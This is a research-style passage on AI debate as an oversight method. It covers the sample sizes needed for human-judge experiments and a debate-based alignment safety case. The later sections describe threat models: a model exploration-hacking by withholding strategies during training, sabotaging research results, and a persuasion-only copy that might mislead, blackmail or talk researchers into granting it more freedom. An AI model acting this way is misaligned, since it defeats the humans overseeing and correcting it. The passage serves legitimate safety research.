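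Some of these questions involve luck, so judges should give probabilities, and researchers should score them over many cases. A judge who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. Researchers should also check whether debate beats simply deferring to the model, and whether it still does as questions get harder and models more capable, as Recchia and colleagues recommend for oversight methods. This experiment would resemble the intended use of debate more closely than the others, though it can't cover questions that never get an answer.

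A developer could run a quicker check before using a particular critic and judge. Elasky and colleagues propose an audit that tests whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. Both parts need tasks with known answers. Adding deliberately false objections would make the second part stricter, because a judge who accepts them is not verifying. The proposal is based on only five pairings of models, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis.

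### How many judgements it takes

Human experiments on debate have often been too small to settle much. Suppose researchers want to know whether a better debater raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 70%. By the Elo formula, this corresponds to an increase in truth advantage from about 70 points to about 147. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of judgements needed in each group is approximately:

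n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much individual verdicts vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to find. Because the difference is squared, small improvements take many judgements to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 per group.

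The debate condition in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had about 92 judges. Comparing two groups of that size would give only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise in judge accuracy from 60% to 70%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence on whether debate works.

The 353 judgements also have to be independent. If each person judges ten debates, a careless or gullible judge affects ten results. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's verdicts, the researchers would need 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 670 per group from 67 people. The COVID-19 experiment had 448 sessions per procedure, but they came from only 68 people. Reusing the same few questions causes a similar problem.

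Two of the proposed experiments need even larger samples. To detect an increase from 10% to 15% in the share of initially correct judges who change their minds, researchers would need about 680 such judges per group. If 60% of people start out correct, they would have to recruit more than 1,100 per group. To find out whether debate's lead over consultancy grows by ten points when the debaters improve, they would need four groups of about 700. The 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues involved tens of thousands of people, so studies of this size are feasible.

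### What debate's safety case still needs

Even if all five experiments favoured debate, a developer would need more evidence before relying on it. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do its research, and ask what would show that the model isn't sabotaging the results. The model works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

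The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A model that plays this well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. That share will not grow once the model is in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

Most of the proposed experiments concern the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect the accuracy of human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and nobody knows what level of systematic error would be low enough. The company would use a paper from the data centre only if it won every one of several debates. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of surviving each debate, it would survive five debates about once in 3,000 attempts. But if it survived because the judges shared a blind spot, more debates would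 add little protection.

The second claim also depends on a solution to obfuscated arguments that works for debaters with realistic computing power. Prover-estimator debate may provide one, but only for questions where small errors don't change the answer. It lacks cross-examination, so a debater could again exploit ambiguous words.

The largest gap is in the first claim. A model could deliberately avoid certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning it. To rule this out, the company would need evidence that the model wasn't passing up rewards it could have had. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't avoiding better strategies during its own training.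 Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and none of the five experiments would provide one.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a session and, on average, 1% of them are bad. It is very unlikely to take 40 bad actions by chance, but almost certain to take at least one, so failure is almost certain if one is enough for sabotage. The sketch therefore covers only work where a few errors are tolerable, and Buhl and colleagues doubt that this will be true of the most dangerous systems. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

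*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers tend to present one after development, to justify releasing the system. For debate, the older practice would mean measuring judges' errors before training begins and changing the procedure in response.

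The imagined company also has a second copy of the model, which can't run code but advises the staff on their research. This copy can affect the world only through persuasion. Buhl and colleagues say it needs a separate safety argument, which they don't provide, covering the risk that it misleads researchers, blackmails them or talks them into giving it more freedom. The experiment on debate-trained models arguing alone would give the company its most direct evidence for or against such an argument.
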